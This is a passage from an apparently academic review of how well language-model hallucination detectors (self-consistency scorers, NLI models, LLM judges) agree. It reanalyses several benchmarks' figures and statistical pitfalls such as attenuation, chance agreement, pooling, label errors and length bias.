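*FaithBench* selected summaries because detectors disagreed about them. It ran five detectors on summaries by ten language models: two NLI-type models from Google, a detector from the company Vectara, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. It kept source passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Annotators started with 800 summaries of these passages and excluded those with unsuitable passages as they worked, which left 660.

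The best detector had a balanced accuracy of only 58% on *FaithBench*, but low scores were almost inevitable because the benchmark's summaries were selected for disagreement among detectors. When two detectors disagree about a summary, exactly one is right, so on a set containing only their disagreements, their balanced accuracies must average 50%. *FaithBench* used five detectors and a looser rule, so this result holds only approximately, but those five detectors' average was still close to 50%, at 51.5%.

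Selection can't directly explain why three MiniCheck models, which took no part in it, averaged 53.5%. The summaries may be hard for other reasons, or MiniCheck may make the same mistakes as the detectors used for selection. However, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports a balanced accuracy of 79.5% on *FaithBench* for GPT-4o with a different prompting method, compared with 56.3% in the original study. The reasoning model o3-mini-high reached 84.0% with the same new method.

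*FaithBench*'s labels are more useful here than its accuracy figures. The annotators marked unsupported content as "benign" when general knowledge or common sense supports it and a reader would accept it. One example is a summary that calls the Model S a Tesla product when the source mentions only "Tesla's Model S". The other labels are "unwanted", for clear hallucinations that aren't benign, and "questionable", for cases on which people might differ.

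Counting benign content changes the comparison between models. The table shows the share of three models' summaries that count as hallucinated.

| Model | Unwanted or questionable | Also counting benign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 54.1% | 62.3% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 62.3% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4% | 83.6% |

Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Qwen2.5-7B are equally unfaithful if all unsupported content counts, but Claude does better if benign content is excluded. The percentages are based on only about 60 summaries per model, so the gap between Claude and Qwen may partly be chance. But benign content was the worst fault in a fifth of Claude's summaries, and those are the summaries on which a strict faithfulness detector and a factuality detector should disagree.

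The accuracy figures hide this distinction because they count benign summaries as sound. An entailment detector would therefore lose accuracy for correctly flagging an unsupported but benign addition. Publishing each detector's flagging rate separately for benign and unwanted content would show how much of the disagreement comes from this difference.

### Self-consistency detectors and judges

None of the studies above includes a self-consistency detector. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, compared such detectors with judges on short answers from Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The questions came from four datasets, with about 500 from each:

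- TriviaQA, which contains general trivia
- HaluEval, whose questions Chauhan treats as adversarial
- SelfAware, from which Chauhan took only unanswerable questions
- PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying popularity.

Chauhan tested six self-consistency scorers, five scorers based on the model's own probabilities, and four judges (the three models themselves and Claude Sonnet 4.6). For each model and dataset, Chauhan chose the scorer with the highest AUROC from each group and set a threshold that best separated correct from hallucinated answers. Disagreement is the share of hallucinated answers that one scorer flagged and the other passed.

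| Dataset | Model | AUROC, self-consistency | AUROC, judge | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B | 0.810 | 0.844 | 22.9% |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 0.653 | 0.651 | 30.6% |
| TriviaQA | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.655 | 0.627 | 50.0% |
| HaluEval | Llama-3-8B | 0.656 | 0.704 | 28.2% |
| HaluEval | GPT-4o | 0.579 | 0.579 | 23.6% |
| HaluEval | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.571 | 0.541 | 25.5% |
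| SelfAware | Llama-3-8B | 0.587 | 0.578 | 31.5% |
| SelfAware | GPT-4o | 0.499 | 0.528 | 4.4% |
| SelfAware | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.499 | 0.528 | 4.8% |
| PopQA | Llama-3-8B | 0.666 | 0.770 | 29.2% |
| PopQA | GPT-4o | 0.774 | 0.744 | 52.0% |
| PopQA | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.787 | 0.728 | 39.0% |

The scorers disagreed most, at 52.0%, on GPT-4o's answers to PopQA, although both were fairly good at identifying errors there. They disagreed least on GPT-4o's answers to SelfAware, where neither was much better than chance. A low disagreement rate is therefore not evidence that two detectors work.

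The rows are hard to compare because the scorers and judges change. On PopQA, the self-consistency scorer for GPT-4o measured how similar the sampled answers were in meaning, and the judge was Llama-3-8B. On SelfAware, the scorer counted exact matches between answers, and the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The range from 4.4% to 52.0% therefore covers several pairs of detectors, not one pair in different conditions.

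Combining detectors often helped when both had some validity. On PopQA with GPT-4o, the best judge alone had an AUROC of 0.789 on a held-out half of the answers, and adding the best self-consistency scorer raised it to 0.841. The gain could arise because averaging two noisy measures of factuality cancels some of the noise, or because the detectors measure different properties that both accompany errors, so combining them adds information.

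Chauhan proposes that the disagreements depend on the type of error. The name DECK comes from a four-cell grid, defined by whether the sampled answers agree and whether the model gives its words a high probability.

| | Sampled answers differ | Sampled answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| High probability | Drift | Entrenched |
| Low probability | Confabulation | Knotted |

Self-consistency scorers should miss the errors in the right-hand column, and probability scorers should miss those in the top row. Both types of scorer should miss entrenched errors, such as a misconception that the model always repeats. A judge could still catch these errors if it hasn't learned the same misconception.

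Chauhan tested the grid partly by checking where different kinds of question fell. In PopQA, 53% to 87% of answers about popular subjects were Entrenched, depending on the model, while Confabulation was the most common cell for obscure subjects, with 38% to 50% of answers. But the test included both correct and wrong answers. When a model has learned an answer, it usually repeats it with high probability, so the answer lands in the Entrenched cell. The result for popular subjects may therefore show only that models answer more of those questions correctly. Repeating the analysis on wrong answers alone would better test whether the errors differ.

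### Near-perfect agreement at chance level

On SelfAware, the self-consistency scorer and the judge gave the same verdict on 95.6% of GPT-4o's hallucinated answers, but both were nearly always wrong. Their agreement rate alone would look like excellent convergent validity.

The chosen self-consistency scorer counted exact matches among five sampled answers, and Chauhan reports that its score was 0 for every answer. Any threshold therefore had to treat all the answers alike, and with Chauhan's threshold they all passed. The 4.4% disagreement is thus the share of hallucinated answers that the judge flagged, about 20 of 453. Almost the same thing happened with Gemini-2.5-Flash.

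A correlation would have exposed the problem, because it is undefined when one of the scores never changes. Agreement rates give no such warning. This is the same weakness that made Consistency and K-BertScore look successful on Begin, except that there the constant verdict was "hallucinated" and usually right. (The next section deals with agreement by chance in general.)

Chauhan calls SelfAware a universal blind spot for detectors that look only at a model's output. The proposed explanation is that the models invent answers confidently and repeatedly, while the judges lack the same knowledge. But the exact-match scores for GPT-4o and Gemini can't show that the answers were repeated. A score of 0 means no two answers had the same wording, yet the threshold placed all the answers in the column for answers that agree. About 72% of GPT-4o's answers were then classed as Entrenched only because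 they had high probability. The evidence for Llama-3-8B is better because its scorer checked for contradictions in meaning. On that measure, 62% of its answers were Entrenched.

The labels may also be at fault. Chauhan counted an answer as correct only if it contained one of a list of phrases such as "I don't know" or "no definitive answer". By this rule, GPT-4o hallucinated on 90.6% of the questions. A sensible answer that expressed doubt in other words would have counted as a hallucination, and a detector that judged it acceptable would have lost accuracy. Thirteen of the 15 scorers had AUROCs below 0.5 for GPT-4o, which could be due to faulty detectors, faulty labels, or both.

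### Detector rankings that change with the task

If every detector measured the same trait with a fixed amount of noise, roughly the same detectors should perform best on every dataset and language model. Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets and four language models and found no such consistency. The table shows the AUROCs of three of the detectors on answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | SelfCheckGPT-NLI | Semantic entropy | Self-evaluation |
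|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.737 | 0.625 | 0.716 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.713 | 0.513 | 0.730 |
| Mathematics | 0.810 | 0.509 | 0.798 |
| Science | 0.526 | 0.613 | 0.659 |
| Code | 0.554 | 0.666 | 0.687 |
| Multilingual questions | 0.661 | 0.648 | 0.505 |

SelfCheckGPT-NLI and semantic entropy are both self-consistency detectors, and in this benchmark they use the same sampled answers. Yet their AUROCs differ by 0.30 on mathematics, and semantic entropy does better on science and code. With such different AUROCs on the same answers, the two detectors can't be ranking those answers in the same way.

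The detectors' formulas may explain the gap on mathematics. Two long worked solutions may fail semantic entropy's test of mutual entailment even if they reach the same result. If every solution forms its own cluster, all questions get the same maximum entropy. SelfCheckGPT-NLI scores contradictions, so the solutions don't have to match. Li and colleagues don't test this explanation, but publishing the number of clusters per question would show whether it is correct.

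The trait may also change between tasks. GPT-4o-mini labelled every output as correct or hallucinated by comparing it with reference answers. "Hallucinated" could therefore mean a wrong option on a multiple-choice test, a program with a bug, or a summary that misreports its source. A detector could do well on one and badly on another without being noisy.

Mittal and Mittal report a more striking change in ranking. They ran four detectors on 200 trivia questions with each of two small models compressed to run on phones and laptops.

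| Detector | AUROC, Llama-3.2-3B | AUROC, Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between answers | 0.836 | 0.873 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| Token margin (from the model's probabilities) | 0.718 | 0.887 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 | 0.892 |

The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.80, and Mittal and Mittal conclude that the order inverts. The evidence for that is very weak. Four detectors can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those have a correlation of −0.80 or lower with any given ranking, so two unrelated rankings would look this inverted one time in six.

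The AUROCs are also imprecise. Llama answered only 12 of the 200 questions correctly and Qwen only 5, so each of Qwen's correct answers determines a fifth of a detector's AUROC on that model. The detectors' 95% confidence intervals overlap on both models, as Mittal and Mittal acknowledge. Their result is a good reason to retest a detector before using it with a new model, but it is not evidence that the detectors measure different traits.

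### Testing the two explanations

Rankings and overall disagreement rates don't show very well whether detectors disagree because of noise or because they measure different traits. A better test is to examine correct and wrong answers separately. If noise is the cause, the detectors' remaining errors should be unrelated within each group. Chauhan reports enough counts to do this for one pair of scorers on Llama-3-8B's answers to TriviaQA. One scorer looked for contradictions among the sampled answers, and the other was P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true.

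| Answers | Flagged for contradictions | Flagged by P(True) | Flagged by both | Expected if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 wrong | 142 | 147 | 119 | 102 |
| 295 correct | 58 | 64 | 29 | 13 |

The two scorers flagged 29 of the same correct answers, more than twice as many as unrelated errors would produce. They also flagged more of the same wrong answers than expected. Unrelated noise around a single trait, factuality, therefore doesn't explain these results.

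The most natural explanation is that both scorers respond to the model's uncertainty. When a model is unsure of an answer that happens to be correct, its samples may vary and it may also doubt its own answer. If so, the two scorers measure the same construct to some extent, but that construct is uncertainty rather than factuality. Labeling mistakes could produce a similar pattern. Chauhan marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer, so some of the 29 may have been wrong.

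In Godbole and Jia's results for faithfulness, the two best detectors also shared more errors than chance would produce. These shared errors seem more likely to come from wording than from uncertainty. In both cases, some of the agreement between detectors comes from something other than the trait they are labeled as measuring.

The evidence that detectors measure different traits is more indirect. *FaithBench* shows that people can separate unfaithful content from unwanted content and that the difference affects a sizeable share of summaries, but it doesn't show that detectors disagree more on those summaries. The best evidence that stability and factuality are different traits is still the earlier finding that some models repeat the same false answers almost every time, because a self-consistency detector can't catch those answers.

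Different traits, noise, thresholds and shared mistakes probably all contribute to the published disagreements. How much each contributes is unknown, mainly because most of the studies measure only one trait.

### The missing parts of the matrix

Campbell and Fiske warned that agreement between methods on one trait is hard to interpret without a second trait for comparison. The next table shows what each study could contribute to a full matrix.

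| Study | Detector families | Trait | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulkarni and colleagues, on Begin | Entailment, judge | Faithfulness | Correlations between methods |
| Godbole and Jia | Claim checkers, judge | Faithfulness | Overlap between flagged claims |
| *FaithBench* | Entailment, judge | Faithfulness, with benign additions allowed | Accuracy, and human labels that separate benign from unwanted content |
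| Chauhan | Self-consistency, judge | Factuality | Disagreement on hallucinated answers |
| Li and colleagues | Self-consistency, self-evaluation | Correctness, defined differently for each task | AUROCs |
| Mittal and Mittal | Self-consistency | Factuality | AUROCs, and scores for individual answers |

Only Kulkarni and colleagues report correlations between detectors. An AUROC compares a detector only with the labels. Overlap and disagreement rates compare detectors directly, but they depend on the thresholds. For most of these studies, calculating correlations would require only the detectors' scores for individual outputs. Mittal and Mittal say they have released theirs.

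None of the six studies in the table measures a second trait, which is the harder gap to fill. Without one, a correlation of, say, 0.4 between a self-consistency detector and a judge on factuality could reflect something specific to factuality or only a general tendency to flag difficult or badly written answers.

Cherif comes closest to a full design, with detectors from all three families scoring the same 600 answers. Four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters answered 150 questions, and six detectors scored each answer. Cherif used one label, correctness, and reports these AUROCs for the pooled answers:

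| Detector | AUROC | Score reversed? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | 0.688 | No |
| Self-consistency | 0.638 | No |
| NLI with the supplied context | 0.584 | No |
| Semantic entropy | 0.527 | Yes |
| Judge | 0.510 | Yes |
| NLI with retrieved passages | 0.454 | Yes |

A multitrait-multimethod matrix needs scores meant to measure different traits, but it doesn't need a human label for every trait. Cherif's detectors provide some of these scores. Under the evidence design described earlier, NLI with the supplied context targets faithfulness, NLI with retrieved passages targets factuality, and semantic entropy targets stability. All three use an NLI model, so the correlations between them would show how strongly scores for different traits agree when the method stays the same, which is one of the comparisons the other studies lack.

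The judge is less useful for this purpose because it is prompted to check each claim against both the context and general knowledge, so its single score mixes faithfulness with factuality. Separate prompts for faithfulness and factuality would have given the matrix a second method for both traits.

Cherif's data would still make a poor matrix. The NLI scores were close to 0.9 for nearly every answer, and the scores based on retrieved passages were close to 0.94, so there was little variation to correlate. The hallucination rate was 93% on one set of questions and 2.5%, or five answers out of 200, on another. Cherif describes only one of the three question sets as coming with passages, so it is unclear what the NLI detector could check answers against on the other two.

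Cherif reversed the scores of three detectors because they tended to give higher risk scores to correct answers than to hallucinated ones. Reversing a score also changes the sign of its correlation with every other detector, so a negative correlation between two supposed measures of hallucination would become positive. A negative correlation between methods aimed at the same trait fails Campbell and Fiske's first criterion, and choosing the direction after seeing the labels would hide that failure. Reversal also doesn't consistently improve detection. With retrieved passages, the reversed score has a pooled AUROC of 0.454, while the original score would have had 0.546.

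Fadeeva and colleagues' dataset has the opposite strengths. It labels faithfulness and truth separately and includes deliberate errors that make the two labels differ. Running Cherif's six detectors on the dataset's claims, with the judge split into two prompts, would supply most of the missing entries.

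## Checking noise, base rates, pooling and human labels

Even a complete matrix can be misleading, because correlations depend on more than the constructs the scores measure. Random error and unequal flagging rates lower them, and pooling outputs from very different language models can raise them. Agreement rates and AUROCs also have weaknesses. Short calculations can reveal most of these problems.

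### Random error lowers correlations

Suppose two detectors' scores would correlate at 0.80 if neither contained random error. The correlation we observe will be lower:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of detector 1 × reliability of detector 2)

If the true correlation between two measures is 0.80 and their reliabilities are 0.60 and 0.70, the expected observed correlation is 0.80 × √0.42, or 0.52. Statisticians call this reduction attenuation and correct for it by dividing the observed correlation by √0.42.

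Attenuation can reverse Campbell and Fiske's comparisons. For example, an NLI detector with a reliability of 0.60 and a judge with a reliability of 0.95 might both be meant to measure factuality. If their true correlation is 0.80, we observe 0.60. If the judge's factuality and faithfulness scores each have a reliability of 0.95 and their true correlation is 0.70, we observe 0.67. Factuality then fails the within-method comparison, though it would pass without random error.

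The correction assumes that the two detectors' random errors are unrelated. SelfCheckGPT-NLI and semantic entropy violate this assumption when they use the same sampled answers, because one odd sample can raise both scores. This shared error inflates the observed correlation, and the correction inflates it further. Drawing a separate set of samples for each detector avoids this.

Reliability estimates that are too low are also a problem, because they inflate the corrected correlation. For example, an observed correlation of 0.60 with estimated reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 gives a corrected value of 1.10, which is impossible for a true correlation. Reporting the corrected and uncorrected values together is therefore safer.

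### Estimating the reliability of each kind of detector

For a self-consistency detector, we can keep the output fixed, draw a second set of samples from the same model, and correlate the two sets of scores. More samples should make the score more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts that using k times as many samples changes a reliability of r to

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Under the Spearman-Brown formula, if five samples give a reliability of 0.60, ten should give 0.75 and twenty 0.86. The formula applies to averages, so it suits SelfCheckGPT-NLI better than semantic entropy.

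Rewording the claims without changing their meaning tests an entailment detector's reliability better than running it twice on the same text. An NLI model normally returns the same number for the same text, so a repeat run would suggest a reliability of 1. We can also change how the detector divides the texts. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a detector that splits an answer into claims and has a judge model check them against overlapping passages of the source. Shortening the passages from 25 sentences to 15, while keeping the overlap at 10, cut the share of flags that were right from 77% to 64%.

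Extracting claims from the whole answer at once, instead of sentence by sentence, barely changed one detector's overall F1 (the two scores were 0.839 and 0.844). F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hallucinations caught. Two versions with the same F1 can still flag different answers, so measuring reliability requires comparing their verdicts on each answer.

We can check a judge for noise by repeating the same prompt or rewording it. Valjakka and colleagues did both with GPT-5-mini on their 900 answers. Under the factual-correctness prompt, the judge disagreed with the human annotator on 124 answers in one run and 116 in another. Based on the published counts, at least 10 of the judge's labels changed between these runs, and the real number could be higher because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

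Rewording the factual-correctness prompt while keeping its criterion changed 4.3% of the labels. Rewording the reference-faithfulness prompt changed 9.9%, though the new version also clarified the definition. Given the flagging rates, these changes correspond to kappas of about 0.91 and 0.73. The same judge was therefore noticeably less reliable across these wordings when it assessed faithfulness.

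### Why a judge that repeats itself may still be wrong

A judge can make the same mistake every time. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) describes a pilot in which a judge gave 20 answers exactly the same scores on two runs. Its reliability was 1.000, and would have been 1.000 however bad the scores were.

Zhu's main experiment used 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points. Zhu built the answers so that the correct verdict on every point was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts on 180 of the answers. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. In one case it credited an answer about refrigerators with mentioning an expansion valve when it hadn't. Repeated runs can't expose this leniency if the judge is lenient every time.

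KR-20, the usual measure of how consistently the checklist points rank the answers, requires only one run, but it mostly reflected the set of answers. It was 0.5223 for Claude's verdicts and 0.5231 for perfectly correct verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers vary more in how many points they covered.

We can make the same mistake with a detector that scores an answer claim by claim. More generally, reliability depends on how much the outputs differ, so we should estimate it on the same outputs as the correlations we want to correct. A reliability of 0.90 estimated on a benchmark with many blatant errors may be far too high for a benchmark where nearly every answer is sound.

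Zhu recommends having the judge score the same answers under several wordings of its instructions. In a simulation of a judge that never varied under a fixed wording but did vary between wordings, this gave an average reliability of 0.865 instead of 1.000. Three wordings weren't enough for a precise estimate, since 90% of the simulated studies gave values between 0.67 and 0.99. Even a precise estimate would show only how much the wording matters, and we would still need known answers or a different method to find out whether the judge is right.

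*EVIDIAL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to judge whether conversations with possibly depressed people contained enough evidence to assess particular symptoms. Five judging procedures had a combined reliability of 0.949. Three newer judges were then tested on conversations edited so that the correct verdict was known. No judge got more than a third right on any of six kinds of edit, while people got 80% to 92% right. Technical faults caused some of the failures, but after repairs the judges still missed the researchers' target of 85%. This shows why high reliability can't replace a test with known answers, though it doesn't prove that the original five were wrong, because the two panels were different.

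### Unequal flagging rates limit the correlation

When detectors return yes-or-no verdicts, the shares of outputs they flag set a ceiling on their correlation. Suppose that one detector flags 100 of 1,000 outputs and another flags 400. Even if all 100 are among the 400, the second detector flags 300 outputs that the first passes. If p is the smaller share and q the larger, the highest possible correlation is

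√(p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)))

For 10% and 40%, this is √(0.06/0.36), or 0.41.

The ceiling can differ greatly between datasets for the same two detectors. Chen and colleagues ran a judge and a version of SelfCheckGPT on two sets of document-based answers. The flagging rates below follow from their published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Dataset | Flagged by SelfCheckGPT | Flagged by judge | Highest possible correlation |
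|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 48% | 56% | 0.85 |
| RAGTruth | 80% | 32% | 0.34 |

A drop in correlation from, say, 0.60 on HaluEval to 0.30 on RAGTruth might therefore have nothing to do with the constructs. Much of the gap in flagging rates on RAGTruth probably arises because Chen and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised SelfCheckGPT's F1. When a detector is poor at distinguishing hallucinated answers from the rest, flagging most answers can give the best F1.

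Continuous scores avoid this ceiling. If the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, we can set the other detector's threshold so that both flag the same share of outputs.

Sometimes, though, the difference in flagging rates is part of the result. In Valjakka and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5-mini, the short faithfulness prompt flagged 654 of the 900 answers and the short factual-correctness prompt flagged 394. The published figures imply that both prompts flagged 391 of the same answers, so the judge considered almost every false answer unsupported as well. The correlation between the two sets of verdicts is 0.53, close to the maximum of 0.54 that these flagging rates allow. Reported alone, the correlation would look moderate and hide this overlap. Matching the flagging rates would have removed the 263 answers that only the faithfulness prompt flagged, which are the answers that make the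 two criteria different.

### Agreement by chance

If two detectors each flag 90% of outputs at random, both will flag 81% of outputs and both will pass 1%, so they will agree on 82% even though neither measures anything.

Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On Mistral-7B's answers, Valjakka and colleagues' NLI model flagged 96.3% and GPT-5.4, with the faithfulness prompt, flagged 99.0%. Two labellers flagging answers at random at those rates would agree 95% of the time. The study's two human annotators agreed on only 90.3% of the answers they both labelled, but they flagged closer to half of the answers, so chance agreement was about 50% and their kappa was 0.81. The annotators' 90.3% agreement is therefore much better evidence that two labellers are responding to the same thing than 95% agreement between the NLI model and GPT-5.4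 would be.

Kappa also depends on how often the detectors flag outputs. If two detectors agree on 90% of outputs and each flags half of them, kappa is 0.80. If each flags 90% of them, the same agreement gives a kappa of 0.44. A lower kappa on a dataset where most answers contain hallucinations doesn't necessarily mean the detectors perform worse.

### Pooling models and datasets

Two detectors' verdicts can correlate across outputs from several models even if the detectors don't agree about which outputs from any one model are hallucinated. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports hallucination rates from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B in the question-answering part of RAGTruth. Suppose two detectors respond only to which model wrote an answer, and each independently flags a random 5% of GPT-4's answers and a random 50% of Llama's. Their verdicts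 are unrelated within each model, but have a correlation of 0.25 if we pool equal numbers of answers from the two models.

The correlation is real, but it shows that the detectors agree about the models, so it is of little use for deciding which GPT-4 answers to check. If we instead correlated the detectors' average scores for each model, as in Xiao and colleagues' matrix of summary ratings, the correlation could be close to 1.

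Pooling could also hide good agreement within each model if one detector is stricter with long-winded models and another with terse ones. The remedy is to calculate the correlations separately for each model and dataset before combining them.

Xu and colleagues' study shows how much the grouping can matter. They treated nine symptoms as traits and the five judging procedures as methods. Each score recorded whether a conversation contained enough evidence to assess a symptom.

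| Data | Same symptom, different methods | Different symptoms, same method |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.738 | 0.309 |
| Chinese conversations | 0.840 | 0.512 |
| English conversations | 0.548 | 0.054 |
| All participants, after subtracting each participant's average | 0.620 | −0.069 |

The pooled figures describe neither language well. Different symptoms were almost unrelated in the English conversations but fairly closely related in the Chinese ones. We can't attribute this difference to language, because the two sets of conversations also came from different sources and used different clinical questionnaires.

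The last row shows the correlations after subtracting each participant's average, which removes most of the influence of how much evidence their conversation contained overall. Someone who talks openly may provide evidence about sleep, appetite and mood, which makes different symptoms correlate. The same-symptom correlation remains high after this adjustment.

Subtracting each output's average forces some scores down when others go up, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that evidence of one symptom tends to exclude evidence of another. If nine scores were unrelated and equally variable, subtracting their average would make them correlate at −1/8, or about −0.13. With only three traits, such as faithfulness, factuality and stability, the correlation would be −1/2. We therefore shouldn't subtract each output's average in a small detector matrix. Subtracting each language model's average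 for each detector score, calculated over hundreds of outputs, removes the differences between models without this side effect.

### Human labels are another method

Human annotation is a measuring procedure with its own errors, although researchers usually treat the labels as the truth. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators to check answers against long documents for a benchmark called TRIVIA+. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Kappa was 0.46 on cases that three people had labelled.

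Agreement can be much higher. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), an Arabic benchmark, reports a kappa of 0.92 on whether an answer contained a factual error. The second group of reviewers checked records that experts had already annotated, which may have made agreement easier. Valjakka and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.83 on HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, but 0.69 on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. The samples were small, so that difference is uncertain.

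If annotators make errors independently and at similar rates, kappa roughly estimates the reliability of one annotator's labels. With a kappa of 0.46, even a perfect detector would correlate with those labels at only about √0.46, or 0.68. Combining labels from three annotators raises the reliability to 0.72 by the Spearman-Brown formula, and the maximum correlation to 0.85, although majority votes don't follow the formula exactly.

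These calculations miss errors that annotators share. In RAGTruth, two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of marked spans, according to Cobus Greyling's newsletter. Yet Yu and colleagues report that relabelling 408 of the responses raised the number of hallucinated spans from 86 to 865. Dividing the text into smaller spans could explain some of the increase, but the original annotators evidently overlooked many hallucinations.

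Yu and colleagues then relabelled a wider set of 2,675 responses and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as in the original labels. They first used a language model to audit the labels, and two of the researchers reviewed the 1,546 cases where it disagreed with the original label. The other labels were left unchanged after a check of 70 found over 98% correct.

This is an efficient way to find missed hallucinations, but it makes the human labels less independent of judge models. A yes-or-no label could change only if the auditor had disagreed with it, so every change brought the labels closer to the auditor's verdicts. Mistakes that the auditor shared with the original annotators were unlikely to be corrected. A judge model might therefore agree with the new labels partly because it resembles the auditor.

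*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of factual errors in medical text, found that first-pass annotators missed both major and minor errors. Adding a judge model's suggestions brought more possible errors to reviewers' attention, but they didn't always agree about them. For the matrix, keeping each person's labels is better than publishing only the final decision, because the individual labels let us estimate reliability.

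### What label errors do to AUROC

Suppose a share a of the outputs labelled hallucinated are actually sound, and a share b of those labelled sound are actually hallucinated. If these mistakes are unrelated to the detector's score, then

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If 400 of 1,000 outputs are hallucinated and annotators find 240 of them with no false alarms, the true number is 1.67 times the labelled number, about the same ratio that Yu and colleagues found. In this case, a is 0 and b is 160/760, or 0.21. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would appear to have 0.82, and a perfect detector would appear to have 0.89.

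Labelling mistakes unrelated to the detectors' own pull every AUROC towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so they shouldn't change which detector looks best, except by chance. Mistakes that resemble a detector's own can change the ranking. Chen and colleagues tested this by scoring detectors on TRIVIA+ with three sets of labels: human labels, the same labels with 15% flipped at random, and labels from a judge model. The table gives F1 scores.

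| Detector | Human labels | 15% flipped at random | Labels from a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.675 | 0.611 | 0.763 |
| Judge with three examples in its prompt | 0.692 | 0.613 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.663 | 0.620 | 0.708 |

The three detectors score almost equally against human labels, but the judge-based detector scores far higher than the others against the judge's labels. Those labels came from the same basic prompt that this detector extends, so its score of 0.929 mostly reflects agreement between two similar judges. The judge's labels matched the human ones only 74.9% of the time, which makes them less accurate than the randomly flipped set, yet all three detectors scored higher on them.

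Label errors probably explain only part of the earlier result from TriviaQA, in which two of Chauhan's scorers both flagged 29 of the 295 answers labelled correct instead of the expected 13. To explain the whole overlap, about 54 of the 295 labels (18%) would have to be wrong, assuming that both scorers flag mislabelled answers as often as they flag other wrong answers and that their errors are otherwise unrelated. That share seems high for trivia answers that all contained the reference answer.

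## Where method variance in detector scores comes from

Random error shrinks when we average repeated measurements, but method variance doesn't. A detector that scores long answers as risky will do so every time. If two detectors share this bias, their scores will agree more than they should, and if only one has it, their scores will agree less than they should.

Suppose that 50% of the variance in each detector's scores comes from the trait, 30% from the method and 20% from random error. If the method effects are unrelated to the traits, the expected correlation between the two detectors is

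0.5 × correlation between the traits + 0.3 × correlation between the method effects

| Correlation between the traits | Correlation between the method effects | Expected correlation between the detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same trait) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 (same trait) | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Two detectors of the same trait correlate at 0.50 if their method effects are unrelated, but so do two detectors of fairly different traits if their method effects are the same. Without any method variance, two detectors of the same trait would correlate at 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. We therefore can't tell from a correlation of 0.50, or of any other size, whether two detectors measure the same thing unless we know something about their method effects.

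### Answer length

Some scores depend on answer length because of how they are calculated. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so it falls as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer 0.12. The original version of semantic entropy uses such probabilities, while the discrete version only counts answers.

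*The Illusion of Progress* measured how strongly several detectors' scores correlated with answer length. It also used the average length of the sampled answers as a detector, treating longer answers as riskier. The AUROCs below are averages over three question sets, and a judge model labelled which answers were factually correct.

| Detector | Correlation with length, Llama-3.1-8B | Correlation with length, Mistral-7B | AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC, Mistral-7B |
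|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.84 | −0.42 | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.31 | −0.75 | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Eigenscore (from internal activations) | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Average length | | | 0.721 | 0.713 |

On Mistral's answers, average length beat every detector in the table except semantic entropy. Dividing a score by length doesn't necessarily remove its dependence on length, since length-normalised entropy still had a correlation of −0.75 with length on Mistral.

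Answer length can raise the correlation between two detectors on one model and lower it on another. If perplexity and semantic entropy were related only through length, we would expect their correlation to be the product of their correlations with length, which is 0.84 × 0.44, or 0.37, on Llama's answers and −0.42 × 0.63, or −0.27, on Mistral's. A researcher could easily mistake this difference for evidence that the two detectors measure the same construct in one model and different constructs in the other.

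Some of the variance that a detector's scores share with answer length may reflect factual error rather than method. *The Illusion of Progress* found that wrong answers tended to be longer, perhaps because a model elaborates on its first mistake.

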